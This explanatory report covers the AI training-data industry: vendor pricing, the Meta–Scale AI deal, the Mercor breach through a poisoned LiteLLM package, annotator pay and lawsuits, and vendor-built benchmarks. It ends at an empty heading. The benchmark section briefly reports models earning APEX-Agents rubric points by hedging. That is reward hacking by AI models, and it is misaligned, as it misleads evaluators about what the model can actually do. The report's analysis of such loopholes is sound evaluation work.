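The estimate measures what it would cost to replace the text, which differs from what its writers could have charged. Most of them wrote for other reasons and had already benefited from their work. If labs had to pay replacement cost, they would train on much less text or have models write more of it. Kandpal and Raffel still make a strong case that the labor behind training data is worth far more than labs spend on it. Their estimate is little help in judging whether vendors pay annotators fairly, because most of the people it covers never worked for a vendor.

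### Buying or hiring

A lab could avoid the vendor's margin by employing its own annotators. If an expert on Mercor earns $85 an hour, the lab pays about $128. If the lab hired the same person at the same rate and spent another 30% on taxes, benefits and management, each hour would cost about $110. But the lab would also have to pay for idle time, so it would save money only if the person did useful work for more than about 87% of their paid hours.

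This is realistic for a programmer who can move between projects, but much less so for a cardiologist the lab needs for six weeks. A vendor can pool such demand from several customers. It also pays for recruiting and credential checks, which the calculation leaves out.

The argument for hiring gets stronger as a lab's orders grow. Model developers paid Mercor about $559 million in the first half of 2026, and Mercor kept roughly $186 million of that. A lab that accounted for much of that amount could afford its own recruiting department. The lab would also keep its training plans private and retain what its staff learned about writing good tasks.

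In practice, labs use both their own staff and vendors. 周 reports that lab researchers usually stay closely involved in setting training goals, data standards and the most important evaluations, while vendors supply experts and run production. One source told 虎嗅网 that nine in ten DeepSeek researchers do some kind of data work. This helps them learn what good data looks like, but it is an expensive way to produce data in large quantities.

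Mercor also offers a compromise in which it recruits and manages the experts, while the lab uses its own software, keeps control of the data and can work with the experts directly. This addresses the concern about secrecy but makes it easier for the lab to do without Mercor later. Mercor itself bypassed Scale AI, through which it had recruited more than a thousand engineers for leading labs. It began selling to the labs directly after some of the engineers complained about how Scale paid and managed them.

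## Two case histories: Meta's stake in Scale AI and the Mercor breach

A vendor can't fill an order without learning some of its customer's secrets. If a lab asks for 1,000 rubrics on drug interactions, the vendor knows that the lab wants better medical answers and how much it will pay for them. The lab's guidelines for annotators describe how it wants its model to behave. Annotators who compare responses from an unreleased model see its mistakes before the public does. RL tasks can reveal even more, because a lab wants tasks that its model passes only some of the time. The vendor can estimate what the model can do from which tasks the lab rejects as too easy or too hard.

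A vendor that serves several labs can also compare them. It learns much less about their algorithms or computing power, and it may never find out whether a lab used what it bought.

In June 2025, *Business Insider* found some of this material publicly accessible. Its reporters reviewed 85 documents, totaling thousands of pages, about Scale AI's projects for customers including Google, Meta and xAI. Anyone with the link could read them, and outsiders could edit some, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files Through ‘Incredibly Janky’ Document*. The documents included at least seven of Google's confidential instruction manuals. In a statement to the *New York Post*, reproduced by the blog Awesome Capital (2025), Scale said it was investigating and had turned off public sharing. There was no sign that the files had led to a breach.

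### Meta buys 49% of Scale

When Meta made its offer, Google had already spent more than a year looking for suppliers other than Scale, and OpenAI, another major customer, had decided several months earlier to cut back, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025). Google had paid Scale about $150 million in 2024, roughly 17% of Scale's revenue.

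In June 2025, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. Alexandr Wang, Scale's co-founder and chief executive, left to become Meta's chief AI officer. The stake gives Meta no votes, but Newcomer's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal* cites one person familiar with the terms as saying that Meta would transfer its voting rights to Wang, who had not previously held voting control. If that is right, a senior Meta executive controls Scale.

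Meta's competitors feared that their orders to Scale would now reveal their research priorities to Meta. Reuters noted that customers often shared proprietary data and prototype products with Scale. Within days, several customers were reportedly leaving.

| Customer | Reported response | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Planned to move its key contracts, after budgeting about $200 million for 2025 | Unnamed sources; Google declined to comment |
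| Microsoft | Backing away | Unnamed sources; Microsoft declined to comment |
| xAI | Looking to leave | One unnamed source; xAI did not respond |
| OpenAI | Phasing out its work with Scale | OpenAI confirmed it |
| Meta | Extended its business with Scale | Scale announced it |

OpenAI is the only departing customer in the table that confirmed its decision, and it denied that Meta was the reason. A spokesperson told Metz (2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*) that OpenAI needed more expertise than Scale could provide. Days earlier, OpenAI's finance chief had said it would keep working with Scale. The deal probably sped up a change that was already under way. Two of Reuters' sources said Google could leave quickly because of how labeling contracts are structured.

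Scale answered its customers in a blog post, *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (Lennon and Levinson, 2025). The company promised that Meta would have no access to its internal systems or to other customers' confidential information, and that it would keep each customer's data and operations separate. Scale also said that Wang would stay on the board but take no part in daily management, and that he would have to step aside where a conflict of interest arose.

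These safeguards cover files and future decisions, but not what Wang and the colleagues who went with him already knew about rivals' orders. Scale said that its directors and employees must keep such information confidential. It also cited outside security tests, but those check whether a stranger can break into a system, not what a director might tell a colleague. Meta had a financial reason to keep the promise, since its stake would lose value if customers left. But Google's $200 million was small compared with the $14.3 billion that Meta had just spent while trying to catch up with Google and others, so rivals had reason to doubt that this incentive would be enough. No public evidence shows that Meta obtained another lab's data through Scale.

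Scale's competitors reported an immediate benefit. Handshake's chief executive told Reuters that demand had "tripled overnight", and Labelbox's chief executive predicted hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue by the end of the year. Both had an interest in encouraging customers to switch, but Handshake's later sales support its claim. When the deal became public, Handshake expected its AI training business to reach annualized revenue of nearly $100 million by the end of 2025, according to Newcomer. In January 2026 the actual figure was $550 million. Labs' total spending was also rising, so former Scale customers probably account for only part of the difference.

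Scale cut about 14% of its workforce a month after the deal, but Heath (2026), in *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal*, reports record revenue for 2025 and an annual run rate of $1 billion. Before the deal, people had expected about $2 billion in 2025 revenue. Scale doesn't publish its sales by customer, so its growth could have come from Meta, governments and ordinary companies while rival labs left.

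By late 2026, Scale was putting more of its effort into building AI applications for businesses and governments. Its new chief executive, Francis deSouza, had been a senior executive at Google Cloud. The company expected applications to overtake its data business within 18 months, according to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026). In early December, Scale laid off dozens of people from the team that serves AI labs, but said it was still investing in that work.

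It is unclear which labs remain Scale customers. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, names OpenAI and Google among those the team works with. Either they kept or resumed some business with Scale, or the description is out of date. Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026), published the same week, lists only one major model developer, Meta, among Scale's customers. Wang, Meta's AI chief, now chairs Scale's board, a more influential position than the ordinary seat Scale described in 2025.

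### The breach at Mercor

Some of the work that Scale lost went to Mercor. A person familiar with the matter told Metz that OpenAI was relying more and more on Mercor by June 2025. Mercor also worked for Anthropic and Meta, so by March 2026 the three-year-old company held material from at least three competing labs.

The attack on Mercor began with LiteLLM, an open-source library that programmers use to connect their applications to AI services. On March 24, 2026, a group called TeamPCP published malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public site where Python programmers download libraries, according to the blog post *Mercor's 4TB Data Heist*. Anyone who installed one of these versions also installed code that stole passwords and access keys. Security researchers call this a supply-chain attack, because the attackers reach many companies through a supplier they all trust. The attack affected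 more than 2,500 organisations, according to the OECD incident record *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), so TeamPCP probably did not single Mercor out.

Mercor had confirmed by April 2 that the attack affected it, and it hired outside investigators. Most of what the public knows about the stolen data comes from another group, Lapsus$, which put the data up for auction and so had a reason to exaggerate. The Record reported a claim of hundreds of gigabytes, while other accounts put the total at about four terabytes. Fortune (2026) mentioned unconfirmed reports that the breach had also exposed labs' datasets and details of their secret projects.

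| Claim | Who made it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The LiteLLM attack affected Mercor | Mercor | Confirmed |
| Attackers took 939 GB of source code, a 211 GB user database and about 3 TB of other files, including video interviews, passport scans and Social Security numbers | Lapsus$ | Alleged; Mercor gave The Record no immediate answer about the group's claims |
| The breach exposed labs' datasets and projects | Reports circulating online | Alleged; OpenAI said it was investigating |
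| The breach did not affect OpenAI's user data | OpenAI | The company's own statement |

The itemised claim lists Mercor's own software and annotators' personal records but not labs' datasets, although the three terabytes of files could include some. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) includes labs' training methods in what the attackers obtained, which goes beyond the evidence.

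Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, two sources told WIRED (*Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach Puts AI Industry Secrets*, 2026). Some annotators on Meta's projects could no longer log hours, according to Particle.news (*Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Breach Tied to LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack*). OpenAI continued its projects while it checked whether the breach had exposed its training data. Anthropic also investigated. Meta had still not resumed work in late July, 茄子 reported.

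Annotators filed at least five class actions. According to The Next Web, one covers more than 40,000 people. No news outlet appears to have reported a ruling or settlement by early December 2026.

### Neutral vendors and shared vendors

Google reportedly planned to leave Scale over the risk of a leak, whereas OpenAI stayed with Mercor after a breach. This may be partly because a hacked company can repair its systems, while Scale's conflict of interest would last as long as Meta kept its stake. The labs had also already been moving away from Scale, and they still wanted the experts Mercor was supplying.

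A vendor with neutral ownership can still have its data stolen. A lab that left Scale for Mercor because it distrusted Meta would still have been exposed to the Mercor breach. Meta was exposed too, since it kept buying from Mercor after acquiring almost half of Scale. Mercor's ownership is also no longer entirely separate from its customers, since Nvidia is one of its investors.

Information can also pass between labs without a hostile owner or a theft. Even when a lab has paid for exclusive data, the vendor's staff remember what made a good rubric and can use that knowledge on the next customer's order. Labs benefit from this when they are the next customer, and general skill is hard to separate from confidential methods.

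Neither case proves that one lab learned another's secrets, and together they are a poor guide to how often that happens. Meta's stake in Scale AI became public because it was a multibillion-dollar investment, and the Mercor breach did because criminals advertised what they had taken. If a project manager told one lab what another was buying, the public might never find out. Laws that require companies to disclose breaches mostly concern personal data, so the theft of a lab's guidelines alone could also stay secret. On the other hand, vendors that protect their customers well seldom make the news.

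### How labs can limit the damage

The simplest precaution is to split orders among vendors, as Google was doing before the Meta deal. This makes a total loss less likely but some loss more likely. Suppose that each vendor has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a year. A lab that uses one vendor has a 5% chance of exposing all its orders. If it divides them equally among four vendors whose risks are unrelated, the chance of at least one breach is

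1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

but each breach exposes only a quarter of the orders. The average share exposed is 5% either way. In practice the risks are related, because vendors use much of the same software. A single attack like the one on LiteLLM could hit all four, in which case splitting the orders would help much less.

A lab can also have the vendor hide the lab's name from annotators. This limits what annotators can pass on, though they may guess the name from the style of the responses or the subject of the project. The vendor's managers still know who the customer is, and anyone who steals their files may find out too.

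Moving work in-house goes further. Foody told Reuters in 2025 that many labs wanted to hire their own annotators to keep their data secure. He had an interest in saying this because his company sells recruiting services to such labs, but Faisal also describes the largest labs as doing more of their data work themselves. Under Mercor's compromise, in which it recruits the experts and the lab supplies the software, a breach at Mercor would still expose the experts' personal records but should expose far fewer of the lab's files. The experts remain a possible source of leaks, since a lab that needs them for six weeks can't stop them from working for a competitor afterward.

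## Workers' testimony, surveys and legal complaints

Confidentiality agreements that protect labs' plans also forbid many annotators to name the customer or describe their work in any detail. Outsiders therefore learn about pay and conditions mostly from lawsuits, a few surveys, and reporters who promise workers anonymity.

### Offices and microtask sites

The best-known case is a January 2023 investigation by TIME magazine. In late 2021, OpenAI had hired Sama's office in Kenya to label passages describing sexual abuse, violence and hate speech, to train a filter to recognise such text. TIME's reporter, Billy Perrigo, interviewed four of the workers and examined internal documents, including payslips. The workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50. All four said the work had scarred them mentally. Sama replied that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after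 tax and had access to therapists, and that the $12.50 also covered premises, benefits, team leaders and quality checkers. Sama ended the project early, in February 2022.

By TIME's figures, Sama's workers received 11–16% of what OpenAI paid, while Mercor passes on about two-thirds of its revenue to its freelancers. The comparison is unfair to Sama because its workers' pay is counted after tax and Mercor's freelancers supply their own computers and workspace.

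Employees of outsourcing firms may not have copies of their own contracts. Pidoux, Kgomo and colleagues (2026) studied content moderators in Kenya and Nigeria, who decide which online posts to remove. The researchers used the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to obtain employment contracts and confidentiality agreements that the moderators had never received. Most of the researchers belong to the African Content Moderators Union, so they know the work well but are also campaigning to change it.

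Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, scores companies from 0 to 10 on pay, conditions, contracts, management and worker representation. It draws on documents, interviews with workers and evidence from managers. In 2023 it scored Scale AI's Remotasks near the bottom of the scale and, in a separate assessment, Sama around the middle. Because Fairwork awards a point only when it has evidence that a company meets a standard, a low score may mean that conditions are bad or that the company supplied little evidence.

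Microtask sites pay by the item and have no office. The fullest recent survey of their workers is in *Data Work in Egypt*, by Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025). Between May and September 2024, they posted an Arabic questionnaire as a paid task on Microworkers and Clickworker and received 639 complete and 308 partial responses. They also held ten small focus groups. Three-quarters of respondents were men, about three-quarters were under 35, and 60% had a science or technical degree.

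Respondents earned an average of $58.76 a month, less than half of Egypt's minimum wage of about $147, but they spent only 12.3 hours a week on the sites. Raymond and colleagues put their hourly pay at $1.22, slightly above the Egyptian average of $1.01. At that rate, 40 paid hours a week would bring in about $210 a month. By local standards, the main problem was therefore a shortage of work rather than the hourly rate. Nearly half of respondents had earned less than $30 in the previous month, so the monthly average overstates what a typical worker earned.

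The earnings figures are also hard to reconcile. Raymond and colleagues say men earned an average of $54 and women $49 "in the three months prior" to the survey. These amounts roughly match the headline figure if they are monthly averages, but if they are three-month totals, hourly pay was about 33 cents.

Workers also had trouble getting paid. One person described waiting 39 days for Clickworker to release money, then waiting again for PayPal to transfer it. In the survey, 120 respondents had used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to collect their earnings. A focus group participant recalled that workers who complained together about a pay cut "took a ban".

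The survey covers AI training, but its respondents also tested apps, watched adverts and wrote fake social media comments. Although some had worked for Remotasks or Outlier, the survey's averages do not describe people who compare chatbot responses for a living.

### Professionals paid by the hour

Vendors pay professionals in rich countries far more per hour, but rarely guarantee them a set number of hours. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a report for The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 people who make training data. Most asked Dzieza to use a pseudonym.

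"Katya" had moved from journalism into content marketing, where AI had taken over much of the work. After an AI interviewer questioned her on camera, Mercor offered her a job if she passed a background check and installed monitoring software. She joined hundreds of people who were writing prompts, ideal responses and rubrics for a customer that managers called only "the client". She enjoyed the work, and the pay was very good. Mercor paused the project two days later and cancelled it within about a week. A later project was nearly identical but paid $8 an hour less, and she was given no extra time for the added task of finding prompts that the model got wrong.

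Nearly all the workers Dzieza interviewed told a similar story of rising demands, tighter time limits and falling pay. In the clearest case, Mercor ended the Meta video project in November 2025 and soon invited thousands of the same people to a project called Nova, where they did the same tagging for $16 an hour instead of $21. It also removed the chat channels where they had asked for help. Mercor told Business Insider that the outlet's information about the cancelled project was "inaccurate", but would not say which details were wrong (*An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*).

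Other vendors also end work abruptly. Annotators on Surge's Data Annotation site may log in to find their task list empty, with no notice of dismissal. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a television worker describes joining and losing seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor responded that it tries to give "as much notice as possible when these projects change" (excerpted in Longreads, 2026).

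People in the industry told Dzieza that much of this instability starts with the labs. A lab that finds its model weak in chemistry orders a batch of data, then pauses the work while it tests the effect on the model. It may then request something different or not return. If the new tasks take longer than the vendor allowed for in its price, the vendor cuts pay or asks people to work faster. A senior employee at one vendor said labs often give the vendor little warning.

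Most of this risk falls on annotators, although the theory of incentive pay suggests that the vendor should absorb some of it. Because annotators are independent contractors, they cost the vendor nothing while idle, so it can recruit more people than it needs and have them compete for each new batch. Katya described everyone in the chat dropping what they were doing to grab new tasks "like piranhas".

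### Why people take the work

Hourly rates vary by a factor of about 200.

| Work | Hourly pay | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Microtasks, Egypt, 2024 | $1.22 on average | Survey by Raymond and colleagues |
| Labeling abusive text at Sama, 2021–22 | $1.32–2 after tax | TIME: payslips and four interviews |
| Tagging videos for Mercor, 2025 | $21, then $16 | Dzieza: an annotator's account |
| Various projects at Outlier | About $35 | Nieman Lab: one annotator |
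| Copywriting for Mercor | From $45 | Dzieza: a job advert |
| Dermatology for Mercor | $250 | The Lowdown's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026) |

Some annotators value the better rates, which compare well with pay in many office jobs. The Outlier annotator who spoke to Nieman Lab, a journalism graduate named McCanna, was looking for a writing job in a field where each opening drew thousands of applicants. McCanna had been working close to full-time for a couple of months, liked that the job was fully remote, and called it "good pay if you're consistent with it". Dzieza met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. The Egyptian respondents' main motive was money, but many also preferred working from home, and nearly half had another job.

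Some annotators dislike the purpose of the work but see no point in refusing it. Peter Valdes-Dapena, a car journalist who lost his job in 2024, critiqued AI-written news articles for Mercor. According to Futurism, he reasoned that quitting would not stop AI.

Mercor told Dzieza that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job when the company was offering "project-based work". That is a fair point about people with another income, but it is less persuasive about those who stay up for tasks that appear at seven in the evening, because flexible work is of little use to people who can't choose their hours. A good hourly rate also doesn't guarantee a good income, since an annotator who gets ten hours a week at $45 an hour earns the same as one who works 40 hours at $11.25.

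Futurism also cites a 2025 finding by the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, that 22% of workers training AI had experienced homelessness. The union wants to organise these workers, and people in difficulty may have been more willing to answer its questions, so the figure is a poor estimate for annotators in general.

Most testimony calls for the same caution, because people with grievances have more reason to contact a reporter, and law firms actively look for them. Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Trainer / Tasker Misclassification*, for instance, appeals to former annotators by listing losses they may have suffered, which gives contented annotators no reason to reply. But fear also keeps some unhappy people quiet, and complaints can be removed. Dzieza reports that Mercor's representatives moderate its forum on Reddit and quickly deleted complaints about the Nova project. Surveys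 that recruit through the platforms have the opposite weakness, since they miss workers who have quit.

Testimony is much better evidence that a practice exists than of how common it is. The pay cut on Mercor's Nova project is well supported because it affected thousands of people at once, but it is unknown whether most Mercor projects had pay cuts.

### Lawsuits over employment status

When Mercor cut the Meta project's rate to $16 an hour, the pay fell below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor would not actively recruit in those states, but that people already on the project could continue. Paying them that rate is lawful if they are genuinely independent contractors, who have no right to a minimum wage, overtime or paid breaks, but in California it would be unlawful if they are employees.

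California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things, a rule known as the ABC test:

- The worker is free from the company's control.
- The work falls outside the company's usual business.
- The worker runs an independent business of the same kind.

The second condition is especially hard for vendors to meet because labeling data is their business. A vendor can point out that annotators choose their own hours, but that helps only with the first condition.

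The most advanced case is against Scale AI, which former annotator Steve McKinney sued in San Francisco in December 2024. The complaint alleged that Scale promised $25–40 an hour and then used an algorithm to reduce or withhold payment, according to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). It also alleged that software took screenshots of annotators' computers and that Scale docked their pay when tasks ran over its time estimates.

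*Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers, reports that Scale disputed the claims but agreed to pay $12.5 million, and that the court has given the settlement preliminary approval. The settlement covers people who did this work while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. King & Siegel sees the payment as a sign that vendors would struggle to pass the ABC test. That is plausible, but companies also settle to avoid the cost of a trial, and no court has decided whether Scale's annotators were employees. In at least one related suit, Outlier annotators said they had to write prompts about violence and abuse without adequate psychological support.

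Clarkson brought a similar case against Surge AI in May 2025. The suit alleges that Surge deliberately misclassified annotators and gained a "major windfall in labor costs", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025). It also accuses Surge of not paying for the extensive training and tests that annotators must complete before a project, according to Dzieza's *Another AI data annotation company gets sued*. In March 2026 Dzieza reported that Scale was settling its case, but mentioned no settlement by Surge.

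Mercor faced three class actions over employment status, separate from the later ones about its data breach. One alleges that a man accepted a project without knowing what it involved, then learned he had to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts or risk losing access to the platform. A fourth suit, *White v. Mercor*, followed in a Texas federal court in May 2026. *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026) reports that the suit accuses Mercor of misclassifying more than 30,000 people to avoid payroll taxes and benefits.

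Morse (2026) reports in *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* that Mercor asked the court in June to send the Texas case to arbitration. In arbitration, the parties agree to have a private decision-maker settle the dispute instead of a court. Arbitration agreements often require each worker to bring a claim alone, which can make a case over a few hundred dollars too expensive to pursue. If Mercor succeeds, a court may never rule on whether its annotators are employees. No news outlet appears to have reported a decision by early December.

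### Privacy complaints against Scale AI

European annotators have challenged Scale over the data it collects about them. On October 27, 2026, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed five complaints about Outlier, each on behalf of one annotator. Two went to the Austrian data protection authority and one each to the authorities in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, sets out three allegations:

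- Outlier placed advertising and analytics trackers on annotators' devices, which passed information about them to companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook.
- It made annotators go through repeated biometric identity checks by a company called Persona.
- Scale did not answer annotators' requests for the data it held about them.

Scale told The Register that the claims were unfounded and inaccurate, and that it tells contributors about Outlier's practices and requires their consent. None of the authorities has ruled.

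Consent may be the hardest point for Scale to defend, because the GDPR requires that people be able to refuse freely, and an annotator who would lose the job by refusing has little choice. Scale has a better argument for the identity checks than for the trackers, because labs need to know who is doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training platforms, including Outlier. Someone who buys an account could work under another person's name, location and qualifications. Preventing this fraud would not explain why an advertising company needs to know which tasks an annotator opened.

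Access requests could also help annotators learn why they lost work. One of Dzieza's interviewees, a Texan with a divinity degree, lost access to Data Annotation without explanation and wondered whether he had worked too much or his quality had slipped. In Europe, the right of access might let someone in his position see the ratings behind the decision.

### How conditions might affect the labels

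Poor working conditions could lower the quality of labels in several ways, but researchers have measured few of these effects. No public study appears to have randomly assigned a vendor's annotators to better or worse conditions and compared their work.

The workers who checked sentences for Jain and colleagues became more accurate in a later round. If experience explains the improvement, a vendor that breaks up a trained team may lose some accuracy. But other things may have changed between the rounds, and a long project can also make workers bored and careless.

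Low pay alone may affect accuracy less than one would expect. In a 2009 experiment on Mechanical Turk, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that workers who were paid more per task completed more tasks but were no more accurate. The tasks were simple, such as putting photographs in order, so the result is weak evidence about whether a vendor can recruit a good cardiologist at half the usual rate.

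Tighter time limits can lead individual workers to cheat. A retail expert whom Dzieza interviewed had to invent requests that a model would fail. After Mercor cut the target time from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, she turned off the monitoring software, asked Copilot and ChatGPT for help, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human. Vendors forbid this because labs are paying for human expertise. One case can't show how often time pressure leads to cheating, but The Lowdown also reports that some Mercor contractors have been caught using AI.

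Honest annotators may work unpaid to meet time targets. Chris, a television producer, switched off Mercor's time tracker while he read instructions, and again whenever he passed the target time. This may protect the quality of his work, but it also makes the target look achievable to managers, who can then shorten it further. The unrecorded time also gives the lab a misleading idea of what careful work costs.

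AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study in which workers in poorer countries spent 22.7 hours a week on platforms, of which 7.8 were unpaid. At that ratio, an advertised $15 an hour would come to less than $10. If annotators aren't paid for reading the guidelines, they have an incentive to skim them and may then apply the wrong standard.

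Competition for tasks may also change whose judgment the lab receives. If hundreds of people try to claim work from one batch, those who are online when it is released and work fastest will complete most of it. Careful but slower annotators will contribute less, as will people who are busy at that time, such as parents putting children to bed.

An annotator who doesn't know what a project is for will find it harder to settle cases that the guidelines don't cover. One worker told Dzieza that when people asked for guidance, the reply was a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes with the caption "Use your judgment". But annotators who knew that a response came from the customer's own model might favour it, which is a reason for secrecy. A vendor can explain what the labels are for without naming the customer, which would remove most of the confusion at little risk to the lab.

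Secrecy also weakens annotators' bargaining power. Matthew McMullen, an executive with long industry experience, argued to Dzieza that workers can't demand pay that reflects their worth if they can't prove what work they have done. If a good record can't help annotators get better work, they have less reason to build one.

Monitoring software can verify hours and catch some cheating, but it measures computer activity rather than thought. Chris's software, Insightful, showed a prompt asking whether he was working if he stopped typing for a few minutes, as annotators do when they closely read two long responses. The retail expert's case also shows how easily someone intent on cheating can get around the software, while honest annotators are still under pressure to look busy.

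If any of these effects were large, labs would have a reason to demand better conditions. But a lab usually sees only the finished batch and its effect on a model, so it couldn't tell that a label was wrong because an annotator had rushed. Katya suspected that Mercor was using Nova to test how little it could pay without harming the data. A proper experiment would randomly split annotators into two groups and give both the same comparisons, one with the usual time limit and the other with twice as long. Experts who didn't know which group had made each label would then check a sample.

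## Benchmarks built or staffed by vendors

Labs test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method for scoring the answers, and publish the scores when they release a model. Models have mastered many of the older benchmarks, which relied on exam questions and public code, so labs now want tests based on professional work. Vendors already have access to the people who can write these tests.

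### How experts write a test

APEX-Agents, which Mercor released in January 2026, tests AI agents on office work in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. As Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* explains, professionals spent 5–10 days building each "world", a simulated project with its own documents and software. They then wrote tasks that depend on those files, with a rubric for each task. According to Epoch AI's *APEX-Agents*, the original version had 480 tasks, 160 per profession, in 33 worlds averaging more than 160 files each.

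Whoever writes a task also needs to solve it, because the quality of the rubric depends on the quality of the solution. A second expert should then attempt the task, or at least check it, because writers easily leave out information that seems obvious to them. The builder then decides which tasks to publish. Publishing lets outsiders find mistakes, but the tasks may end up in labs' training data, and a model can then answer from memory. Researchers call this problem contamination, and many builders keep some tasks private to avoid it.

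A language model usually grades the work against the experts' rubric. Mercor ranks models on APEX-Agents by mean score, the average share of criteria they meet. It also calculates Pass@1, the share of tasks on which a single attempt meets every criterion. An agent that meets eight of ten criteria on every task has a mean score of 80% and a Pass@1 of zero, so a high mean score doesn't show that the agent can finish a job unaided.

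Rubrics can also have loopholes. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) announced in September, in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, that the revised test no longer rewards noncommittal answers. Models had evidently been earning points by hedging on questions where a professional would have to commit to an answer.

### What vendors publish

Mercor's other tests include APEX-1, a set of written tasks in banking, consulting, law and medicine. They also include two tests it built with companies that buy AI. It built APEX-SWE with the coding company Cognition and APEX-Accounting with the finance software company Ramp. Mercor's experts come from firms such as Goldman Sachs, McKinsey and Latham & Watkins. Mercor also runs other organisations' tests and publishes the results. The scores below are from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* in November 2026, and the task counts are from its *Benchmarking methodology*.

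| Test | Maker | Tasks in Mercor's run | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Mercor | 240 | 84.2% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| APEX-1 | Mercor | 400 | 81.1% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| APEX-Accounting | Mercor, Ramp | 100 | 71.5% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| APEX-SWE | Mercor, Cognition | 200 | 67.6% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| SWE Atlas, questions about code | Scale AI | 124 | 56.5% (Muse Wonder 1.0) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Scale AI, Center for AI Safety | 2,158 | 57.9% (Muse Spark 1.1) |
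| GDPval | OpenAI | 213 | 88.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| HealthBench Professional | OpenAI | 525 | 64.5% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Princeton, OpenAI | 500 | 98.2% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

The tests use different scoring methods, so a higher percentage doesn't mean that the work was easier.

Scale AI has run public leaderboards since 2024. Its tests include SWE Atlas, in which a model must explain unfamiliar code, and SWE-Bench Pro, which has 1,865 long programming tasks. According to the software company Tessl, Scale split SWE-Bench Pro into a public part, a held-out part and a part based on companies' private code.

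Scale also created two tests with the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. Humanity's Last Exam consists of difficult academic questions with short answers. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues published in October 2025, has 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as animation and architecture. People compare the AI system's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. This is slower than grading with a rubric, but it leaves fewer loopholes for a model to exploit.

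Even good benchmarks of this kind leave out much of a real job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed APEX-Agents, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index for Epoch AI. They expect models with higher scores to be more useful. But they don't think a high score would show that AI can automate a whole profession, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

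### Mercor's map of untested work

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* (2026) compares 29 benchmarks with the US Labor Department's catalogue of 923 occupations and 18,797 work tasks. A language model matched each benchmark prompt to the tasks it resembled, and Mercor counted a task as covered if at least five prompts matched it. By that standard, the benchmarks covered 924 tasks, about 5% of the total, and at least one task in 208 occupations. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

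The map shows which work people have tested, but not how well AI does the rest. Coverage is uneven even within office work. Benchmarks cover many of a lawyer's tasks but hardly any of a legal secretary's, although AI could affect both jobs.

Mercor's selection rules lower the totals. Mercor left out benchmarks that leading models had already mastered and limited the number for each group of occupations, which excluded many software tests. It also required every benchmark except its own to have at least 25 public tasks. Mercor calls the results provisional and acknowledges that any incomplete list makes coverage look lower than it is. The company also has a commercial interest in the gaps, because it could sell tests and training data to fill them.

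### Tests that a lab pays for itself

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in nine major sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and OpenAI published 220 of them. In the original evaluation, other professionals compared each model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Mercor instead had Gemini 3 Flash grade the models' work, so the 88.3% in the table does not measure how often professionals preferred the model's work or called it a tie.

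HealthBench, from 2025, has 5,000 conversations with rubrics written by 262 physicians. Its 2026 successor, HealthBench Professional, uses 525 conversations between clinicians and a version of ChatGPT. In about a third of them, the clinicians try to provoke mistakes. Longer answers can satisfy more criteria by mentioning everything, so the scoring subtracts 2.94 points for every 1,000 characters above 2,000.

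OpenAI doesn't sell training data, but it has a different conflict of interest because it ranks its own models against competitors'. It chose conversations that were difficult for its own models, which should put them at a disadvantage. Yet four of the five best models in Mercor's run are OpenAI's. They could have benefited from training on similar criteria or from being graded by an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4. But GPT-6 Astra also comes first on MedXpertQA, a multiple-choice medical test by Chinese researchers that needs no judge, so its lead in medicine may be real.

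### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

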